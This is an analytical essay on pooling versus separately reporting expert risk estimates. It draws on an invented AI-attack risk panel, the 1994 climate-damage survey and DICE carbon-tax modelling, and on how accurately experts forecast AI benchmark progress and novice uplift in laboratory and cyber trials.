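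More data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Yao and colleagues explain that when the true model isn't among the candidates, Bayesian model averaging eventually gives all the weight to the model closest to the truth, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Suppose the true annual probability in the running example were 1%. With enough years of records, the machine learning account would end up with all the weight, because 1% is closer to 3% than to 0.1% on that measure. The estimate would settle at 3%, even though a weight of 31% on the machine learning account would have given 1%.

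Yao and colleagues recommend stacking in such cases. An analyst leaves out one observation at a time, has each model predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate. In the example, stacking would find the 31%. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for statistical models generated by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them. But stacking requires observed outcomes, so analysts can't use it to weight models of attacks that have never happened.

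Averaging can still be useful when models are missing. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician Edward George's argument that an average can come closer to the truth than any single model on the list, because it can represent possibilities between the models. This helps if the true risk lies between 0.1% and 3%, but not if both disciplines have overlooked a route to the harm and the risk is 10%.

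An organiser can at least reserve some weight for accounts that nobody has thought of. If an unknown account had 10% of the weight and its annual probability could be anything from zero to 10%, the estimate in the running example would lie between 1.4% and 2.4%. The 10% weight is a guess, but leaving the unknown account out amounts to guessing a weight of zero.

### Where the weights come from

Weighting accounts equally is as arbitrary as weighting disciplines equally, because splitting either an account or a discipline in two changes the estimate. Accounts allow a partial remedy that groups of people don't. If an account is split into two versions, they should share its original weight, just as the probability of rain stays the same when a forecaster distinguishes drizzle from showers. The practical difficulty, according to Zanetti and colleagues, is that adding models makes it more likely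 that some overlap and are counted twice, while leaving models out makes it more likely that the list is incomplete.

The probabilities assigned to the evidence are also open to dispute. The drop to 0.68% depends on 0.2 and 0.8, and someone who chose those figures after seeing the result could produce almost any answer. It would be better if supporters of each account stated, before a study begins, how probable they consider each possible result. This would also expose vague accounts, because an account that allows for almost any result gives each one a low probability and so gains little when one of them occurs. Yao and colleagues show that making a model's initial assumptions ten times vaguer can cut its weight to about a tenth, even if its estimates hardly change.

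Past attacks can't supply the weights, because attacks are so rare that the weights would change very slowly. In the running example, a year without an attack would lower the machine learning account's weight only from 50% to 49.3%. Seismologists have the same problem with strong earthquakes. Some score their models on small, frequent earthquakes instead, but Zanetti and colleagues point out that this assumes a model that predicts small earthquakes well will also predict large ones. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model with experiments on how much AI helps novices. A domain account that correctly predicted the results would deserve more weight, but it could still be wrong about skilled attackers.

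### Experts who share a discipline but not an account

The example so far has assumed that each discipline has one account, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives reasons to doubt. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, and classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. This supports the idea that estimates depend on causal accounts.

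But those accounts didn't follow the boundaries between disciplines, since LeCun and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists and reason differently. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that people's own AI assistants will block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate them. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligent system would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If both joined a panel, the average of their estimates would not match any account that a machine learning expert holds. The interviews don't show how often experts on attacks divide in this way, because they were about existential risk and the guests were not a representative sample.

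Experts who give the same figure may have different accounts. Suppose one machine learning expert reaches 3% by multiplying 0.6 by 0.05, as in the running example, and another by multiplying 0.3 by 0.1. If a test proved that the capability exists, the first expert's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 10%. An organiser who wants to weight accounts should therefore group experts by their reasons and their estimates for each node, and use their disciplines only as a first guess.

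### Ranges of probability

If nobody can defend a particular set of weights, the organiser can give a range of probabilities. With no restriction on the weights, the range in the running example is 0.1% to 3%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows experts to give bounds instead of a single probability, including for yes-or-no questions.

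Such bounds can be informative even when experts are very unsure. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for probability ranges for five major changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a restructuring of Atlantic currents. From these, they derived a cautious lower bound on the probability that warming would trigger at least one of the five. The bound was 16% for warming of 2–4 °C above the 2000 level and 56% for greater warming. A government that considered a 16% chance unacceptable would not have needed a more exact figure.

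In the running example, the range from 0.1% to 3% includes the regulator's limit of 1%, so it doesn't settle the decision. Evidence about which account is right can't narrow the range either, because a weight of 0% or 100% stays the same after any finding. To learn anything from such evidence, the panel has to rule out some weights. If it agreed only that the machine learning account's weight was between 20% and 80%, the estimate would lie between 0.68% and 2.42%. After the disappointing test result, it would lie between 0.27% and 1.55%.

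The regulator can also work backwards from the limit of 1% a year. The estimate exceeds this limit if the machine learning account has more than 31% of the weight, so the panel only needs to agree on whether the weight is above 31%. After the test result, the estimate would still exceed the limit only for someone who had given that account more than 64% of the weight before the test.

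## Reporting the estimates separately

An organiser who cannot defend any particular weights can report the estimates separately. In the running example, whose figures are invented, the regulator would then receive two annual probabilities, 3% from the machine learning experts and 0.1% from the domain scientists, along with each discipline's reasons. The main arguments for doing this come from climate research, where a survey published in 1994 found a similar gap between disciplines.

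### Keith's objection to averaging

David Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) is the source of the earlier objection to per-head weighting, that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

In the running example, nine of the twelve experts, or 75%, hold the machine learning account. Suppose that one of the two accounts is right, that both were equally likely at the outset, and that each expert independently had a 60% chance of choosing the right one. The odds in favour of the majority's account would then be

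$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{9-3} \approx 11.4$$

which is a probability of 92%. But if all the experts had simply adopted the view that was standard in their training, the count would carry no information and the probability would still be 50%. It would be 75% only by coincidence.

Granger Morgan, Keith and others wrote CCSP 5.2, a 2009 guide to scientific uncertainty, for the US Climate Change Science Program. They wrote that choosing experts is fundamentally different from drawing a random sample to estimate a true value, because a single outlier may be right and everyone else wrong.

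Keith thought analysts should take difficulty in combining opinions as a warning to try a different kind of policy analysis, and he did not propose a better formula. In his view, too much climate analysis built tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to weigh all the costs against all the benefits. Such an analysis has to cover the whole problem, so it depends on combined opinions wherever the science is unsettled. Keith preferred narrower analyses, which he considered more robust and better suited to the people who actually make decisions.

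A narrower analysis of AI-enabled attacks might compare safeguards under each discipline's account, but it would not help a regulator who has to compare the total risk with a limit.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates* (1996) is a companion essay in the same volume of *Climatic Change*. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) cites both essays for the position that analysts should present estimates separately when groups of experts appear to hold different paradigms. Separate reporting is easier to adopt than Keith's alternative because an analyst can keep the same risk model and run it once for each group.

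### Morgan's advice on when to combine

CCSP 5.2 bases the decision whether to combine estimates on how far experts' probability distributions overlap. If they overlap a lot, the choice of weights and pooling rule makes little difference. If some hardly overlap, as can happen when schools of thought differ strongly, Morgan and his co-authors say it is often best not to combine them and to run the analysis separately for each school. Decision makers can then see whether the disagreement is critical to the choice of policy or, as sometimes happens even with deep disagreements, hardly affects it.

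Morgan goes further in his later *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, saying it is generally better to show the range of judgements than to combine them. If experts have very different models of the science, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. He adds that analysts should never combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, one whose output does not change in proportion to its input.

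In the running example, averaging the annual probabilities before compounding them raised the 50-year risk from 41.5% to 54%. Morgan's rule would prevent this, but it is stricter than the mathematics requires, because an analyst can also avoid the problem by drawing every value in a run from the same expert, as SaferAI did.

Morgan also warns that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict anything in it. He is more doubtful of experts' ability to predict when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, as it does for attacks. Reporting estimates separately doesn't solve this problem, since both disciplines may lack a sound basis for their figures.

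### Nordhaus's survey of climate damage

The economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts in depth about the economic damage that global warming might cause. They came from the natural sciences, economics, other social sciences and technology. Each expert estimated the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile loss of world output under three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. In *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) described the range of estimates as enormous, as was the difference between disciplines, particularly between natural scientists and mainstream economists.

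Roughgarden and Schneider list the answers of the 18 experts who completed this part of the survey. The table gives the average estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2090, as a percentage of world output, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Group | Low estimate | Median estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 5.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Environmental economists | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.3% |
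| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | −0.1% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| All 18 experts | 0.7% | 3.6% | 8.0% |

The natural scientists' average median was almost nine times that of the other social scientists. Even their average low estimate was above the other social scientists' average high estimate. Following the advice in CCSP 5.2 would mean analyzing the two groups separately.

The groups were very small, however. The natural scientists' averages fit only one combination of respondents, two people with medians of 21% and 5%. The environmental economists' averages likewise fit only one combination, three people with medians of 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Their average of 6.6% falls between those of the other two groups, although none of the three held that middle position. The difference between natural scientists and everyone else accounts for only about 37% of the variance across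 all 18 medians, which is too little to count as a disciplinary split on this scale.

The combined figure of 3.6% doesn't describe anyone's view either. Fifteen experts gave medians of 3% or less, and three gave medians of 5% or more. Other ways of combining the same answers give very different results. In later work, Nordhaus used a trimmed mean, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest estimates and gives 1.8% for 3°C of warming. Weighting the three groups in the table equally gives 7.0%.

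Trimming applies the same rule to every expert, but it removed both natural scientists because their estimates were among the three highest. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that Nordhaus's damage distributions therefore did not represent the natural scientists. A reader who saw only the trimmed mean would not have known that natural scientists had taken part.

Some of the disagreement may have been about what counts as damage and how to value it, rather than about what warming would do. The experts who expected more damage tended to place a larger share of it outside the standard national accounts, which leave out things like the loss of species. Roughgarden and Schneider saw this pattern after setting aside the two highest and two lowest estimates.

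### From damage estimates to a carbon tax

Roughgarden and Schneider put the survey's estimates into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. DICE weighs the cost of climate change against the cost of cutting emissions and calculates an "optimal" carbon tax. Nordhaus had originally used his own estimate of the damage, which was 1.33% of world output at 3°C and rose with the square of the temperature. Roughgarden and Schneider replaced this with curves of the form

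$$d(T) = aT^{\,b}, \qquad b = \frac{\log(d_6/d_3)}{\log 2}, \qquad a = \frac{d_6}{6^{\,b}}$$

where $T$ is the warming in degrees and $d_3$ and $d_6$ are the damage estimates for 3°C and 6°C by 2090. The natural scientists' average medians were 13.0% and 38.5%, which gives $d(T) = 0.0231\,T^{1.57}$.

The optimal carbon tax was about six times as high with this curve as in the original model, and about three times as high with the average high estimates of all 18 experts. The natural scientists' ordinary expectation therefore justified a higher tax than the whole panel's pessimistic one. An analyst who worked only with the pooled estimates could not have discovered this.

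The disagreement made less difference to the temperature. In the model, the world would warm by 2.77°C by 2105 under the policy based on the natural scientists' medians, and by 3.20°C under the policy based on Nordhaus's own estimate. The split would therefore have mattered much more to someone setting a tax than to someone planning for the climate of 2105.

Roughgarden and Schneider also combined the experts' answers by fitting a distribution to each person's answers and giving all 18 equal weight. They then ran the model 1,000 times with damage estimates drawn from the combined distribution. The table shows the optimal tax for 1995, in 1990 US dollars per ton of carbon.

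| Source of the damage estimate | Optimal tax |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own estimate | $5.24 |
| Pooled experts, median run | $22.85 |
| Pooled experts, mean of all runs | $40.42 |
| Pooled experts, 95th percentile | $193.29 |

Almost a quarter of the runs gave a lower tax than Nordhaus's own estimate, and another quarter gave at least $50. Higher damage estimates accounted for only about a third of the difference between $5.24 and $40.42. The rest came from the model's non-linearity, because a few draws with catastrophic damage greatly raised the average tax. Using a single average damage estimate would have missed most of this effect.

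Roughgarden and Schneider knew of the advice against pooling experts with different paradigms, but they did so anyway because some of the groups had only a few people. They also published the separate curves and warned that the combined distribution was not a consensus. They could do both because they had each expert's answers, which anyone can pool later but nobody can recover from a pooled figure.

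### How economists' views moved

Later surveys asked many more economists about climate change. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school ran one in 2009 and a follow-up in 2015. For the follow-up, it approached everyone who had published on climate change in a highly ranked economics journal since 1994. The institute said that policymakers and journalists often portrayed economists as more conservative than scientists on climate policy. *95% consensus of expert economists* (dana1981, 2016) reports that 365 economists completed the 2015 survey and that they strongly agreed that governments should put a price on carbon pollution.

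Economists have also used such surveys as Roughgarden and Schneider did. Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed setting uncertain values in climate-economy models from a survey of economists who had published on the subject. They wanted official US estimates of the cost of carbon emissions to reflect the views of the wider profession, since critics said the models relied too heavily on the opinions of their builders.

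For its next survey, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists, and 738 took part. The respondents widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century were likely to exceed the costs.

Economists in the later surveys supported much stronger action than would be optimal in a model based on the low damage estimates of 1994. But this doesn't show how much their damage estimates had changed. The participants were different, and the questions about policy differed from Nordhaus's question about lost output. The economists in the 2021 survey were also optimistic about the cost of zero-emissions technologies, and cheaper technology makes an ambitious target worthwhile even if the expected damage stays the same. People who favour strong action may also have been more willing to answer.

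Even so, the later surveys show a weakness of the pooled figure. The 3.6% combines the views that 18 people, most of them economists and other social scientists, held at one time. If economists later raised their estimates, a reader with only the 3.6% could not tell which part of it was out of date. With separate figures, the reader could replace the economists' estimates and keep the natural scientists'.

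The surveys don't show which discipline was right in 1994. The world had not warmed by 3°C, so there was no outcome to compare with the estimates of 13% and 1.5%. A later change in economists' opinions doesn't show who was right either, because a whole profession can move in the wrong direction.

Steve Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, blames economists' low damage forecasts partly on surveys that "diluted extreme warnings from scientists" with economists' optimism. The 1994 answers fit this description, since the natural scientists' 13% went into an overall average of 3.6%. Dilution makes an estimate worse only if the scientists were closer to the truth, which the survey cannot establish, but the average did conceal a disagreement that mattered for policy.

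### What a separate report should contain

For the invented panel, most of a useful report would fit in one table.

| | Machine learning experts | Domain scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 9 | 3 |
| Annual probability of the attack | 3% | 0.1% |
| Spread within the discipline | None | None |
| Probability that the capability exists | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability of harm given the capability | 0.05 | 0.01 |
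| Main reason | Attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI will soon supply | Attackers mostly lack practical skill and organisation, which AI does little to change |
| Result that would change the estimate | AI gives novices little help in a harmless laboratory exercise | AI gives novices a lot of help in the same exercise |

Readers can judge from the number of experts how much evidence there is that a disciplinary view exists. For a small group whose members disagree, it is best to print every estimate. Nordhaus's readers would have learned much more from "1.5%, 1.9% and 16.3%" than from an average of 6.6%.

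However, printing individual estimates by discipline can make people identifiable. CCSP 5.2 describes the usual practice, in which organisers publish the experts' names but do not link them to particular answers. This reduces the influence of peer pressure, especially on extreme estimates. If a discipline has only two or three experts, colleagues may be able to guess who said what from the discipline's label. In the climate survey, even the group averages reveal the natural scientists' answers. An organiser can reduce this problem by recruiting more people from the smaller discipline or asking permission before publishing individual figures.

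The figures for each node show whether the disciplines disagree about AI, attackers or both. Organisers can also ask experts to rate their own knowledge of each subject. Morgan and his co-authors prefer self-ratings to having experts rate each other, which can cause arguments when opinions differ strongly. A domain scientist might report high expertise on the harm and low expertise on the capability, and readers could then take the scientist's harm estimate more seriously than the capability estimate.

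The reasons need to be specific enough to check. In his elicitations, Morgan usually brought a junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature and could point out when an answer conflicted with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changed the answer. More often, the expert knew about it but distrusted it, for example because of how the researchers had calibrated an instrument. The report can leave out mistakes that the expert corrected, but it should include real disagreements like the one about calibration, so that a reader can ask someone to check the instrument.

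It also helps to ask each expert how the true value could be far above or below their range. Morgan and his co-authors say that this can be quite effective against overconfidence, while general training seems to do little. The answers belong in the report because they show what experts in each discipline think they may have overlooked.

A report that lists the disciplines' estimates separately can still include combined figures if it states how each was calculated. For the invented panel, it could give the linear and logarithmic pools, each calculated once with equal weight per expert and once with equal weight per discipline. These four figures range from 0.55% to 2.3%, and showing them all keeps readers from mistaking any one for the experts' shared opinion.

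### Describing disagreement in words

Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, and more than 100 experts helped to write it. On questions such as how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, the report describes the range of expert views and the reasons for them, without combining the views into one probability. This approach suits a document for many governments, which may tolerate different levels of risk. It also avoids precise figures where there is little evidence.

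Readers can interpret the words in a verbal summary very differently. Morgan reports a test in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency science committee assigned probabilities to terms that the agency might use in its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 among members. In the running example, machine learning experts and domain scientists could both call the attack "unlikely" while meaning very different probabilities, and the regulator would not see the disagreement. A verbal summary works best for explaining why experts differ, and it needs numbers beside it to show by how much.

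The way a group writes its summary can also make the disagreement look smaller. Morgan says in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that consensus judgements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may often have narrower ranges than interviews with individual researchers reveal. He advises the IPCC to ask each member of a writing team for an individual assessment before the team begins its joint one. An organiser of an AI risk panel could do the same and publish the individual assessments alongside the agreed text.

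### Readers who average or choose for themselves

If the report gives no single figure, readers may make their own. Stephen Schneider raised this problem when IPCC experts were preparing emissions scenarios for the 21st century. He wanted them to assign a probability to each scenario, because policy analysts would otherwise have "to work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". The experts declined and expressed no preference among the scenarios.

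The objection is weaker against a separate report that gives each discipline's probability, since readers then have to guess only how much to trust each discipline. But a regulator who averages the two figures gives the disciplines equal weight, perhaps without realising it. If the report prints the combined figures with the rules used to produce them, the regulator can at least see that other weights are possible and what they would lead to.

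Readers may also pick the figure they like. A developer who wants to release a system can quote 0.1%, and a campaigner who wants to stop it can quote 3%. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, answer a similar objection by arguing that decision makers find experts' probabilities most credible when they fit their own values and priorities. If so, pooling offers little protection against this, because someone who dislikes a pooled figure of 2.3% can dispute the weights or commission another panel. Reporting the estimates separately makes selective quotation easier, but also easier to expose, because the other figure is on the same page. That helps most where regulators have to give public reasons for their decisions.

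Lempert and colleagues propose returning to the kind of analysis that Keith wanted. Analysts start with the available policies, look for the conditions under which each would perform badly, and search for a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of conditions. They bring in probabilities at the end, in a form that readers with different beliefs can use. For example, they might report that one policy is better than another for anyone who puts the probability of high climate sensitivity above a stated level.

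Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. Analysts still have to choose which models and policies to examine, and they may leave out a condition under which the favoured policy fails. When little can be done to hedge against several dangers at once, a conventional analysis with probabilities is probably more useful. The choice between releasing an AI system and withholding it may be such a case, though developers can often release a system in stages or with extra safeguards.

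### Labels that harden camps

Reporting by discipline could make a temporary difference of opinion look like a permanent feature of two professions, and the history of the climate survey suggests that this is a real danger. Fifteen years after the survey was published, CCSP 5.2 cited it as having revealed "a systematic divide between social and natural scientists' considered opinions". Only two of those damage estimates came from natural scientists, and they differed by a factor of four. One of the environmental economists was more pessimistic than one of the natural scientists.

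Labelling estimates by discipline can also affect the experts. A domain scientist who reads that "domain scientists say 0.1%" may hesitate to give 2% next time, or may feel obliged to defend the profession's figure. No study of AI risk panels has measured this effect. Organisers can guard against it by collecting estimates before anyone sees results by discipline, and by showing individual estimates so that any overlap between disciplines is visible.

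It may be better still to organise the report by the experts' reasons and mention their disciplines second. Experts can then change their minds without seeming disloyal to their profession, and the report can represent a machine learning expert who agrees with most biologists. Organisers would still need to record everyone's discipline so that readers can check whether one field's training or evidence dominates a position.

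### Fringe views beside well-supported ones

A report that puts two positions side by side can make them look equally credible, even if one has strong evidence and the other has almost none. Stating how many experts support each position helps only a little, because that number also depends on whom the organiser invited.

*Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM, Application to Climate Sensitivity* (Ha-Duong, 2008) presents a way of combining opinions that does not weight a view by how many experts hold it. Ha-Duong tested it on answers that 16 experts gave in 1995 about climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. The method protects minorities on a panel, but an organiser who uses it has to be strict about who joins, because a single eccentric expert could have as much influence as a large group.

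Morgan's answer is to decide who belongs on the panel before asking for estimates. He wants organisers to include all the major perspectives within the range of "responsible expert judgments". Someone has to decide what counts as responsible, and an organiser could use that power to exclude an unwelcome view. Organisers should therefore admit experts on the basis of their qualifications and evidence, never the size of their estimates. Judged by size alone, the natural scientist who expected a 21% loss of world output at 3°C of warming looked like an outlier. For 6°C, that expert's median estimate was a 62% loss and the high estimate was a total loss. Whether this was a fringe view depends on the reasons behind it, which a trimmed mean does not take into account.

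The report can also state how well each position fits the available evidence. If one account failed to predict the results of several experiments, readers should see that next to its probability. This is fairer than giving the account less space because it has few supporters, and it lets the assessment change. In 1995, a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C and one above 4.5°C could both have looked like fringe views. When Ha-Duong compared the 1995 answers with newer research, only a sensitivity below 1.5°C had become less plausible.

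## Which discipline has been more accurate, and on what

An organiser who gives one discipline more weight needs evidence that its members judge the relevant nodes better. The most direct test would compare their forecasts with actual attacks, but attacks are so rare that this would take decades. Experts have also predicted when AI would reach certain abilities and how much it would help novices in a laboratory, and some of those predictions can already be checked against results.

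### Waiting for an attack

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, a year without an attack has a probability of 0.97 if the machine learning experts are right and 0.999 if the domain scientists are right. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in the domain scientists' favour by 0.999/0.97, or about 1.03. Starting from even odds, the number of quiet years $n$ that would favour them ten to one is given by

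$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.97}\right)^{n} = 10, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(0.999/0.97)} \approx 78$$

A single attack would favour the machine learning experts by 0.03/0.001, or thirty to one, enough to outweigh about 115 years without one. But even if their estimate of 3% a year is correct, there is about an even chance of no attack in the first 23 years.

Real evidence would be harder to interpret. The calculation assumes that the annual probabilities never change, while AI systems and defences change every year. If a regulator restricts AI systems because of the 3% estimate, years without an attack no longer show what would have happened had it not acted. And after an attack, investigators may disagree about how much AI contributed to it.

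Evidence about a single node arrives faster. A test proving that the capability exists would favour the machine learning experts by six to one (0.6/0.1), while one proving that it doesn't would favour the domain scientists by 2.25 to one (0.9/0.4). Even the weaker result would provide as much evidence as about 28 quiet years.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025, so the forecast was wrong by more than five years. Most of the experts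 expected the survey's other capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thought that AI had probably reached one of those too, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

Many of these experts were familiar with the virology in the test, but the answer depended on how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters made the same mistake as the biologists, and no machine learning group answered the question, so the result doesn't show whether machine learning experts would be more accurate on the capability node.

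Machine learning experts have a track record on other questions about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

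As a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Todd also predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also did not expect AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time until the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

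The largest error came from machine learning researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. An organiser who gave these researchers all the weight on the capability node would have relied on a forecast about 28 years too late.

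Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, compared with an actual 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark and the one closest to the subject of AI-enabled attacks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

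The FrontierMath forecasts also depended a lot on who made them. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI discusses expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, even though Todd was more optimistic than most of his fellow forecasters. Unless the surveys scored the benchmark differently, two groups that follow AI closely disagreed more than many disciplines do.

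These results modestly support giving machine learning experts extra weight on capability. Todd ranked AI experts above superforecasters, but nobody has scored them against biologists or security specialists on the same questions. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy specialists, so their record doesn't reflect machine learning expertise alone. The misses are also correlated. Todd writes that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Anyone who expected the older trend to continue would have missed on almost every benchmark, so ten wrong forecasts may reflect only one or two mistakes.

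### A trial with novices

Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps untrained people do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless versions of relevant tasks over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

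The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless.

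Other measures looked better for AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by a factor of 1.3, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

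Before the results were known, 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters predicted them. The table below shows their median forecasts, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
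| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, and the virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory knowledge, were furthest off.

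The virologists did better on the ratios. They expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, and their ratio of 1.3 is closer than the superforecasters' 2.0 to both the raw result and the pooled estimate. This comparison is rough, because a ratio of two medians can differ from what a typical member of the group believed. The virologists' main error was to overestimate, more than fourfold, how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or were thinking of the supervised novices they usually meet.

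The differences between the groups are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. Comparing the superforecasters with all the domain experts gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The medians kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples when they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, so the order could still be due to chance.

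Ranking forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial gives somewhat stronger evidence. The top 20% were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the ranking had been pure luck, the chance of no virologists among those 15 would have been about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% cutoff was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial.

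That last point limits what any such trial can show about forecasters. If the forecasts were exact success rates, four successes among 77 people would be about a billion times as probable at 16% as at 40%. An eight-week trial can therefore refute a figure far more decisively than 78 years without an attack. But it refutes only one figure, and a group that misjudged beginners once might do well on a question about defences or trained attackers.

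The survey included no machine learning group, so its results can be used to compare domain scientists with superforecasters but not with machine learning experts. Someone who knew mainly that AI had beaten the virologists on their own test might have expected even more than 40% of the novices to succeed.

### Why the novices failed

A later analysis suggests that the AI models were partly responsible for the trial's result, which many people would read as evidence about hands-on skill and therefore as a result for the harm node. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one core task, which began with a choice of materials and method that could be made entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had also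 requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The others might also have failed at the practical stage, so 41% is an upper estimate. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions less well. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. If they are right, what looked like a lack of manual skill was partly a lack of AI capability, and machine learning experts might have been useful judges of how long that lack of capability would last.

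Studies of computer-based tasks support the same conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. By contrast, the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial was about a 1.4-fold increase for a typical laboratory task.

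The gap between computer and laboratory results may vary between studies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task they could analyse. The institute gives no success rates for these studies, so it is hard to tell whether its tasks were easier, its models better or its participants more skilled at using them.

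*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. AI's effect on completing a whole simulated attack was mostly not statistically significant, although one might expect AI to help more in cybersecurity, where no physical work is needed. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Half of the participants with AI met refusals from the models, a problem Active Site had tried to avoid by removing filters. The paper gives no forecasts by discipline.

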